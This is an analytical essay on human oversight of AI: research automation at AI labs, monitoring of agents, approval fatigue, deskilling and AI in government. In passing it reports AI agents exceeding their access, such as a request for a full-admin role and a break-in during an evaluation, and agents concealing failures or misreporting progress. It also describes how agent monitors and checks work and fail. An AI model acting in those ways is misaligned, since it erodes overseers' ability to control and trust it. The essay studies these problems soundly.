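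In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, describe the upper levels:

- At **AL3**, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
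- At **AL4**, "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- At **AL5**, AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without a person.

In August, Anthropic put 26 per cent of the work at AL4, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and more than 90 per cent at AL3 or above. It found no area at AL5. Claude "leads" a task at AL4, but the definition leaves open whether the supervisor has to approve the result (a person in the loop) or can merely intervene (a person on the loop).

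Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages. It acknowledges in its post on measuring the pace of AI development that its own models did the rating, so Claude was judging its own contribution. The records may also overstate the agents' share of the work, because agents log everything while researchers settle some questions in unrecorded conversations.

About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software checks every action before an agent takes it, and blocked about 21,000 of the more than 1 billion decisions that Anthropic analysed, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. People may read those 50 thoroughly, unlike the names on Lavender's list, but software chooses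 them, and people never see the other flagged transcripts. Reading a few dozen transcripts at random each week would help people estimate what the software misses.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar shift. By its own measurements, the company had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for each eight-hour day of human work. To follow all of it, an average researcher would have to watch about 25 hours of agent work in an eight-hour day, on top of doing her own.

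OpenAI reports that people still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and that they have the final say over whether to expand, halt or release a system. They also have to steer the agents. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. An AI classifier produced this figure and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which are probably the ones where human judgement matters most.

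All the figures from both companies are self-reported. Each has reasons to impress investors with how much its models can do and to reassure the public that people remain in charge, so the direction of any bias is hard to judge. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own staff. The evaluators could start by rating a sample of the work.

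### The economics of checking

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) offer a general explanation for what is happening to the reviewers. In their model of the spread of AI, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because verification depends on human time and experience. They expect that as work that machines can measure and do becomes cheap, profits will move to whatever remains scarce, such as reliable checks and the ability to insure an outcome.

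An example with invented numbers shows why cheap production leads to unchecked work. Suppose a software change is worth $500 to a firm but has a 5 per cent chance of containing a fault that would cost $3,000, so the expected damage is $150. A person can check the change for $50 and catches 80 per cent of faults, which reduces the expected damage to $30.

| Firm's expected gain per change | Production costs $400 | Production costs $10 |
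|---|---|---|
| With a human check | $20 | $410 |
| Without a check | −$50 | $340 |

The check is worth $70 in both columns, so the firm should check every change it can. At the old cost of production, the firm would have stopped making changes when its reviewers ran out of time, because an unchecked change lost money. At the new cost, the same unchecked change earns $340, so the firm has reason to keep going. It can therefore end up with most of its code unread without distrusting its reviewers or valuing them any less.

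This assumes that the firm pays for its own mistakes. If customers bear two-thirds of the damage, a check saves the firm only $40 and costs it $50, so the firm would skip the check even when a reviewer was available. Making the firm liable for the full damage would restore its incentive to check, which is one reason to take seriously the role Catalini and colleagues give to insurance and liability.

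Catalini and colleagues recommend a "sandwich", in which people supply the intention, machines do the work, and people verify the result and answer for it. The company only partly kept verification in human hands, because it used machines for much of that too. The main doubt about the theory is that if software can check software for a few cents, the cost of checking may fall almost as fast as the cost of production. But software checks best against a standard that someone has already written down, such as a test the code must pass. People still have to judge whether the test captures what anyone wanted, which takes the human time that Catalini and colleagues expect to stay scarce.

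### How agents push people out of the loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of current agents makes people unlikely to use their scarce time well. Two of the three work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their position paper draws on other people's research.

They argue that the user has two jobs, getting her task done with the agent and protecting everyone from its mistakes. The agent keeps interrupting her task with requests for approval, until she approves them without much attention. If she wants to check its work, she faces a long record of plans, tool calls and intermediate results, which the agent generates faster than she can read. The agent's summary is quicker to read, but agents sometimes conceal failures, and their stated reasoning may differ from what drove their actions.

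The longer she works this way, the less practice she gets at the task itself, and the skill she needs for supervision may fade. Mitchell and colleagues summarise this effect as "oversight degrades the overseer". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in 1983 as an "irony of automation". A machine that handles all the ordinary cases leaves its operator badly prepared for the rare and difficult ones that remain.

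Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that approvals from tired users could make the agents worse, because developers often treat approval as a sign of success and train on it. Suppose users approve 80 per cent of plans from a version of an agent that lists the risks, and 95 per cent from a version that leaves them out. Training on approvals would favour the second version even if its plans failed more often. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop and do not measure it. It could arise without bad intent if the data do not distinguish careful approvals from tired ones.

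Some of their remedies concern the moment of decision. The user might record her own view before seeing the agent's, or choose among several options instead of accepting or rejecting one. The agent could finish a logical unit of work and present it as a whole, and ask permission only for actions that need human judgement. Other remedies fall to the employer, who could:

- rotate people between supervising and doing the task unaided
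- schedule breaks
- keep the job of approving away from anyone who benefits from approval
- stop rewarding sheer output
- plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

The company that He and colleagues studied measured its success by merged changes per engineer, which is the opposite of one of these.

Most of these remedies take more of the reviewers' time, which is already the bottleneck. Rotation and unaided practice reduce output, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that people will learn to satisfy whatever measure an employer adopts. Giving reviewers fewer, better-chosen decisions takes less of their time, and there is some evidence that people make such decisions well.

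### Approvals and interruptions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default for permission before each action that might do harm. Users approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for a whole piece of work.

A 97 per cent approval rate could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless. To find out, Anthropic had a research vendor plant an error, roughly as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. The vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests, which fits the fatigue explanation.

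Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 it let through. If a tester had also reviewed those 116, the number of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 937 to 943. On these figures, having a person approve each step added almost nothing to safety.

The company that sells the product ran this study, and the result supported a decision the company wanted to make. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command, so a developer with a real database at stake might do better. The comparison also omits how often each reviewer blocked something harmless, which matters because a check that refused everything would catch every dangerous command. Even so, these flaws could not easily reverse a gap as wide as the one between 14 and 89 per cent. In August 2026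 Anthropic began making auto mode the default, and people moved from in the loop to on the loop for most individual actions.

Many experienced users seem to have stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners.

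Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts. The interruption data give the objection some support, but people who stay for 750 sessions may always have been more attentive, or may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. An interruption also shows only that the user noticed something, not what she missed. Careful human review can still stop a harmful change, as when the maintainer of a software project rejected an agent's harmful code in a UK test.

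### Whether people can choose goals without checking steps

Users who reject an agent's plans but approve its commands keep the decisions about what to do and give up the decisions about how to do it. Anthropic reports that in a typical Claude Code session, people make most of the first kind of decision and Claude makes most of the second. The laboratories describe their own work in the same way. HotHardware reports that "research taste", the judgement of which problems are worth solving, keeps people in the loop at Anthropic. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a tiny part of what its agents wrote. This is weak evidence that people do the planning, because choosing a direction takes far fewer words than writing the code for it, so planning would be a small part of the text even if the agents did all of it.

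In principle, a person can control the goal and ignore the steps, as people do with their accountants. Pettit calls this virtual control. But it works only if she can see the results and the steps do no damage she would have forbidden.

Agents can fail the second condition because no instruction covers everything. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The person had chosen the goal, but the method would have created a serious security risk. An automated check stopped it. A much worse case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Nobody had chosen the break-in. According to OpenAI's incident report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably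 responsible. It then paused some of its training for two weeks, so people could still stop the work, but only once they knew what had happened.

The first condition matters more for research, where each result influences the next goal. Suppose a researcher has agents test 200 ideas, of which 40 are good, and the agents report the wrong verdict on 10 per cent of both the good and the bad ideas. They recommend 36 of the good ideas and 16 of the 160 bad ones. She chooses freely among these 52, but 31 per cent of them are bad. If the errors favour a certain kind of idea, they also steer her research towards it without her knowing. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior loses real authority in the same way when her subordinate knows more than she does.

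She can recover most of that authority without watching every step. If she repeats the 52 promising experiments herself, which is about a quarter of the work of repeating every experiment, she will find the 16 mistakes and lose only the 4 good ideas that the agents wrongly rejected. So people can still choose the goals without checking most steps, provided that they verify the results they rely on and something reliable blocks dangerous actions. Researchers also need to be able to run an experiment and recognise a bad one.

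OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. A human researcher would then choose from a list of proposed questions, presented with the results that supported them. She could reject any of them, as Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans, but those users usually know what they wanted before they see the plan. If the agents had also chosen the earlier questions and interpreted the answers, she would have little knowledge of her own for judging the next proposal.

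## Whether reviewers keep their own judgement: doctors, workers and chatbot users

A researcher who leaves all her experiments to AI agents may gradually lose the skill she needs to judge their work. This *deskilling* is hard to measure in most jobs because few employers record how well people work once the AI is turned off, though some hospitals do so for colonoscopy.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can analyse the camera's video and mark suspicious areas on the screen. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

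### Polish doctors with the AI switched off

Four Polish centres introduced such a system at the end of 2021 in a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the doctors' unaided work in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after.

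| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors later examined 648 patients without AI and found adenomas in 145 of them. At their earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and less focused without it. In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping them.

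In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior has good reason to study less when her subordinate is reliable. The Polish doctors had no such reason when the AI was off, because they alone were looking for adenomas. If the explanation is right, they had carried over a habit that made some sense only when the AI was on.

The last row of the table shows that doctors did better with the AI on than with it off, but no better than they had done before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already declined from using it. Zhou (2025) replies in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI before.

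The Polish study can't establish that AI caused the decline. The trial randomised the days on which doctors used AI, but every centre got the system at about the same time, so there was no comparison group without it. Something else that changed that winter could be responsible. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that this extra work could explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have shown whether they were rushing.

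The later patients were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the estimated effect. Doctors found the same number of advanced adenomas per examination, so there is no sign that they missed more of the dangerous growths, though these were so rare that a difference could have gone undetected.

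### Later studies in Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, the Norwegian researchers Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors' unaided skill changes after they have used AI. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant gain or loss of unaided skill in either group.

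The Norwegian result does not directly contradict the Polish one, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once the AI is gone, but they did not measure unaided work during the AI period, so they can't tell whether any deskilling had occurred. Their estimate for the experienced doctors is also too imprecise to rule out a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the one in Poland.

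*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found that adenoma detection without AI did not decline over three years at a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half its examination rooms. But a letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it, and also found more large adenomas without it. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors from serious growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones. If so, a doctor's detection rate could hold steady while she became worse at finding the most serious growths. However, the researchers matched similar patients after the fact, and those examined with AI may have differed from those examined without it in ways the study did not record.

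*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in bowel cancer, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. The evidence that AI helps while it is in use is stronger. In *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, Calafiore (2026) describes an American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, which found that AI raised adenoma detection whatever the doctor's skill. A hospital could reasonably accept some deskilling in return for this benefit, provided the system rarely fails and the doctors can still tell when it does. No randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

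### Following wrong answers

Automation bias is much older than chatbots. The Straits Times mentions drivers who followed satellite navigation into rivers, and students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency. A chatbot can have a similar effect on reasoning, and it also gives a plausible explanation for its answer.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with puzzles that tempt people into a quick mistake. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants answered seven such puzzles. Some could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

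In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. Those with the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its correct answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71 per cent of those where its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent of those where it was wrong, whether or not they consulted it.

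Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, in which a person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny and treats it as her own judgement. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one defined task and keeps control of the reasoning. The term overlaps heavily with automation bias but puts more emphasis on people's failure to form any view of their own.

The 80 per cent figure overstates how much judgement people gave up, because many of them would have made the same mistake alone. Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points across all puzzles, but people consulted it on only 53 per cent of them. If a wrong answer did harm only when someone asked for it, there were about 27 fewer correct answers per 100 consultations. So of the 80 people in 100 who accepted the chatbot's wrong answer, roughly 27 would otherwise have been right,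 and the other 53 would have been wrong anyway.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half its answers were wrong and their overall accuracy rose by only about 5 points. This excess confidence would make them less likely to check its answers next time.

Shaw and Nave then tried to change how much people relied on the chatbot. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate but hardly affected how often they followed wrong answers. In a third experiment, the researchers paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. People did better and may have become somewhat less credulous, but wrong answers from the chatbot still reduced their accuracy. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's mistakes. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test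 were less likely to follow them in the first experiment, but not in the second.

The chatbot was right about as often as people working alone, so following it was not foolish on average. But people did little to separate its good answers from its bad ones. The puzzles were also designed to mislead, and the participants were not experts. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that Shaw and Nave consider AI as influential in today's decisions as intuition and deliberation, but results from such puzzles are not enough to support that claim.

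### Handing over personal decisions

The puzzles had correct answers, but people also ask chatbots questions whose answers depend partly on their values, such as whether to leave a partner or what to say to a friend. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude without reading users' messages themselves. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her values, or her actions don't fit those values.

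They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might persuade her that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort her view of reality. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature when she otherwise wouldn't. Or it might draft a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks.

By this definition, a person can lose a skill without being disempowered. Someone who uses satellite navigation may forget how to navigate by the stars and still go where she wants. A person can also be disempowered while successfully pursuing her goals, if an AI has manipulated her into adopting them.

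Sharma and colleagues could not usually see what people did after a conversation, so they measured the *potential* for disempowerment. The most common of the three severe kinds was the potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. All three were more common in conversations about subjects such as relationships and health than in technical ones. Some users had Claude write dozens of romantic messages, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending each. A few who had sent such messages later regretted it, and one said "it wasn't me".

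Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and this held for all three kinds of disempowerment. The ratings come only from people who chose to give feedback, and they gave it before anyone knew how the advice would turn out. Some users may also want to defer to someone else.

Whatever the reason, Mitchell and colleagues' worry about training AI on users' approval applies here too, because such training could reward behaviour that weakens people's judgement. Sharma and colleagues tested part of the idea on a *preference model*, which predicts which answers people will prefer and is used to train chatbots. The model sometimes ranked the more disempowering answer higher, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

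### Whether feeling in control shows control

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. The users most often reported a stronger sense of personal agency, or feeling more in control of their lives. One man had repaired a door with a chatbot's help, and a flight attendant had used one to become a DJ.

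These gains mattered more to people than the chatbots' mistakes. An American business owner, whom the study calls Rhonda, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was almost done, but ten hours before the meeting it failed to produce the presentation. She kept using it because a chatbot had also helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult.

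Jigsaw, a unit of Google, led the study, and Google sells chatbots. The study recruited only daily users, so it probably missed people who had tried chatbots and stopped using them. Beacock and colleagues warn that an immediate feeling of agency may not lead to lasting ability or real power.

That warning fits the other evidence. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, participants' confidence rose more than their accuracy, and Claude's users gave higher ratings to some of the conversations that put their judgement at risk. Feeling in control is therefore weak evidence of being in control. But the door is fixed and Rhonda did leave the cult, and those outcomes don't depend on how the users feel.

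One useful test is what would happen if the person wanted something else or no longer had the chatbot. The man with the door chose the goal, could see whether the repair had worked, and may now know how to do it again. Someone who sends his partner a chatbot's scripts word for word may get the reply he hoped for, but he has learned little about how to hold the conversation himself. If he can't say what he would have written, it is also unclear whether the relationship reflects what he wants.

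People with unstable lives, such as those who lacked money or family support, reported the largest gains in agency. They may have had the most to gain, but they may also face the greatest risk, because Sharma and colleagues found more potential for disempowerment in conversations with vulnerable users. Few people in Beacock and colleagues' study felt they had more power over institutions or the direction of society. A German participant said of AI's effect on society, "I can't stop it," and her chatbot had given her no way to influence society's decisions about AI.

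### How sensible reliance can use up shared knowledge

People who work things out for themselves often teach others. A programmer who solves an unusual fault may post the solution online, where thousands of people can find it. If she asks an AI instead, she may get her answer sooner, but other people don't learn from it.

The economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar modelled this problem in 2026. Kallel (2026) explains in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that their model distinguishes general knowledge, which a society accumulates slowly, from knowledge of a particular situation. When a person makes the effort to learn about her own situation, she gets an answer for herself and adds a little to general knowledge. AI can replace the answer she would have found, but it does not add to general knowledge.

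A simplified example with invented numbers shows why people would let this happen. Suppose 1,000 programmers each have a problem to solve. A programmer who solves hers herself gets a benefit of 8, minus 5 for the effort, so she gains 3. Her solution is also worth 0.01 to each of the 1,000 programmers. If they all solve their own problems, each gains another 10 from the shared solutions.

| Value of the AI's answer | What each programmer does | Her own gain | Gain from shared solutions | Total |
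|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Solves the problem herself | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 6 | Asks the AI | 6 | 0 | 6 |

When the AI's answer is worth only 2, each programmer does better by solving her own problem. When it improves to 6, each gains 3 by switching to the AI and loses only the 0.01 that her own contribution was worth to her. But once they have all switched, each is left with 6 instead of 13, so the better AI has made everyone worse off even though nobody made a foolish choice. In the full model too, more accurate AI does not always increase welfare.

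In the model, the loss can also reinforce itself. General knowledge and knowledge of a particular case are each more useful when combined with the other, so as general knowledge shrinks, a person's own effort achieves less and she has even less reason to make it. Acemoglu and his co-authors call the end result *knowledge collapse*.

Collapse is possible only if people readily cut back their effort when AI makes it less rewarding. Programmers who enjoy solving problems, or whose employers insist that they do so, might maintain the stock of knowledge. The research agents that OpenAI uses could also add to it if the company published their findings. Kallel stresses that catastrophe is not inevitable and recommends better ways of collecting verified human knowledge.

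He also cites a 25 per cent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The decline fits the model but is only partial evidence for it. If AI now answers the routine questions and people still post the difficult ones, the site could lose a quarter of its activity but a much smaller share of its value.

### What practice can preserve

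Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people alternate between supervising a machine and doing the work themselves. Doctors at the Polish centres came close to this, performing 47 per cent of examinations without AI after it arrived, yet their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, even very frequent practice did not prevent it. Unaided detection did not fall at the Japanese hospital, where half the rooms had no AI. The Straits Times notes that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand from time to time, but this established custom does not test how much practice is enough. Budzyń and colleagues want randomised trials in which doctors switch between periods with and without AI.

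Trainees have to acquire a skill before they can preserve it. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, but showed no clear improvement once they no longer had it. The Straits Times reports that Amazon requires more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. That arrangement relies on skills the senior engineers learned largely without AI. If the junior engineers don't get similar practice, Amazon will eventually run short of people who can review the changes.

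Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having people record their own view before they see the machine's. Budzyń and colleagues list such *cognitive forcing* techniques as something to study, and Shaw and Nave's results suggest they could help people catch some of a chatbot's errors. People working alone solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Someone who had written down the correct answer to one of these would notice if the chatbot gave a different one, and have a reason to check. On the other 54 per cent, their own answer would be wrong, and if it matched the chatbot's, the agreement would falsely reassure them.

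Feedback could help with those shared mistakes, as it may have done in the third puzzle experiment. Zhou describes a unit at Stanford that tells doctors their detection rates and how long they spend inspecting the bowel, and helps those with low rates to improve. To help with deskilling, the unit would also need to track how well doctors work without AI. The Polish centres could track this only because they kept switching the system off. Had they used it for every patient from the end of 2021, they would have had no later unaided examinations to reveal the fall in doctors' unaided detection rate.

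## AI in lawmaking and government

A government that relies too much on software can change the rules for everyone, including people who never used the software or agreed to it. Albania has announced a role for AI in awarding public contracts, the United Arab Emirates plans to revise its laws with AI, and the US Department of Transportation has planned to draft safety regulations with it. On paper, all three plans leave the final decision to people.

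### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included Diella, an AI avatar with the face and voice of a well-known actor. Diella would oversee public procurement, the state's purchasing of goods and services. Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

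Rama and his government set the aim. Parliament had already amended the procurement law in 2024 to allow AI in several stages of a tender. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) reports that agencies may use AI to help draft tender documents, run electronic auctions, pause a tender after a complaint and monitor the finished contract. The amendments do not name an institution liable for the software's mistakes.

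Rama later described a less powerful role for Diella than the title of minister suggests. In a speech published on the Albanian Government's website, he said a commission would still make the final decision using information from Diella, though much of the work before that would be done without people. The Albanian Government also expects Diella to collect bidders' records from more than 40 public registries, so that officials can't tamper with the records.

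Suppose five companies bid to build a road, and a registry wrongly lists the lowest bidder as owing tax. If the software excludes that company, the commission can still choose freely among the other four, but it may never learn of the mistake. The excluded company has every reason to complain, and Rama has promised that anyone will be able to check the process by hand. If he keeps that promise, a losing bidder will be much better placed to challenge a decision than Poland's unemployed, many of whom didn't know that software had sorted them.

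There is little evidence that Diella has done any of this work. In February 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) described it as still a chatbot and quoted an IT expert who saw no public evidence that it made decisions by itself. Brojka understood that the government would buy a separate system for procurement, and considered the claims about corruption unsubstantiated.

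Experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations were more favourable, and credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, according to Charter 97 (2026). But they wrote in December, only three months after the appointment, and Albania was also reforming procurement in other ways, such as moving ministries' purchasing to a central body. In November 2026 Rama still described much of the AI's role as yet to come. He announced a second system, Gjoni, which would "soon" handle a range of procurement processes, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*.

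Prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) notes that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and that prosecutors had not indicted anyone as of August. But the case shows a weakness in the idea of an incorruptible minister. Someone who controls the software could rig thousands of tenders, far more than a bribed official handles. Brojka adds that even without tampering, software trained on past tenders could learn to favour the companies that won them corruptly.

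### The UAE's plan to revise its laws

In April 2025 the UAE's cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to connect the country's federal and local laws with court rulings, official procedures and public services. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet* quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, saying the system would track the laws' daily effects on people and the economy and regularly suggest changes. The government expected it to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper*.

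A white paper from January 2026, which the cabinet's secretariat wrote with the AI company Presight and the consultancy PwC, gives more detail. *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, explains that the software would look for gaps and conflicts in the law and draft new legislation for people to review. The software would then measure how each law performed, and officials could use the results to adjust that law.

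The choice of measurements would strongly affect what the software suggests. If officials judged a tenancy law by how quickly landlords filled empty flats, the software might keep suggesting easier evictions. A reviewer could reject each suggestion, but nothing in the data would prompt her to consider a law that gave tenants more security.

At the launch, the cabinet's secretary-general said authority must remain "firmly human", according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). The white paper likewise puts an authorised person in command at every critical point. But these people answer to the country's rulers, not to voters. The UAE's Federal National Council, half of whose members are elected by a limited electorate, can discuss bills but cannot block them. The plan could therefore keep people in the loop at every stage while most residents still have no say in the law, as was the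 case before AI.

None of these announcements names a law the system has drafted, so nobody outside the government can judge the drafts. It is also unclear whether the UAE needs to legislate faster. Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate* (2026) reports that the UAE had changed 90 per cent of its laws in four years, and the new office existed for only the last nine months of that period.

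### "Good enough" rules in the United States

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's AI model Gemini. Regulations are the detailed rules that agencies make under powers granted by Congress. A presenter had told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. One employee took this to mean that staff would proofread what Gemini produced.

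The department's political leaders set the aim, which was largely speed. Gregory Zerzan, its general counsel, wanted a draft ready for White House review within 30 days of the first idea, and said getting one from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he told colleagues, according to notes of the meeting. The rules in question help prevent aircraft crashes and gas pipeline explosions.

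Staff could still correct a bad rule, and the White House could send it back. For most rules, an American agency must also publish a proposal and consider public comments, and people harmed by the final rule can challenge it in court. These protections are stronger than those the benefit claimant or the Polish job seeker had. But the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump returned to office, so it had fewer people to catch mistakes before publication.

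AI may also affect how officials read the comments. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that agencies are developing tools to sort comments. If an engineer points out that a draft pipeline rule omits a type of valve, and the software files her comment with 3,000 general complaints about cost, the official may never read it. She could still argue in court that the agency ignored her comment, but only after it had finished the rule.

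Courts require an agency to explain why it chose a rule, and they judge the rule by that explanation. The presenter dismissed most of the text in the introductions to these documents as "word salad" that Gemini could write. If officials choose a rule and have software write a plausible justification afterwards, the public may debate reasons that played no part in the decision.

Little is known about the results. One employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule. In the demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the text that would have become law. Two senior technology officials doubted the department's claim to be ahead of the rest of the government in using AI, and one thought it was mostly marketing.

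### How a drafter can decide without a vote

AI *drafts* when it writes a text for someone else to adopt, *advises* when it assesses facts or recommends an option, and *decides* when its output takes effect without anyone's approval. The American plan is to use AI for drafting, the UAE's is to use it for drafting and advising, and Rama describes Diella as an adviser to a commission. None of these gives a machine formal authority, but a drafter or adviser can gain real authority by controlling which options reach the people who vote.

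The political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this power in 1978. In a simple version of their model, a parliament votes on a weekly benefit that now pays $60. Its median member wants $100, so half the others want at least that much and half want no more. Members prefer whichever amount is closer to the one they want, and they can only accept or reject the draft.

At $60, the benefit is $40 below the $100 that the median member wants, so she will accept any amount between $60 and $140, and a majority will vote with her. A drafter who wants a generous benefit can win with a proposal of $139, and one who wants to save money can win with $61. The benefit differs by $78 even though the members, their wishes and the voting rule are the same.

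| Present benefit | Drafts that would pass |
|---|---|
| $60 | $60 to $140 |
| $80 | $80 to $120 |
| $95 | $95 to $105 |

The worse a law is, the more power the drafter of its replacement has, because members will accept more provisions they dislike to get rid of the old law. This should worry a parliament that asks AI to fix its most outdated laws first.

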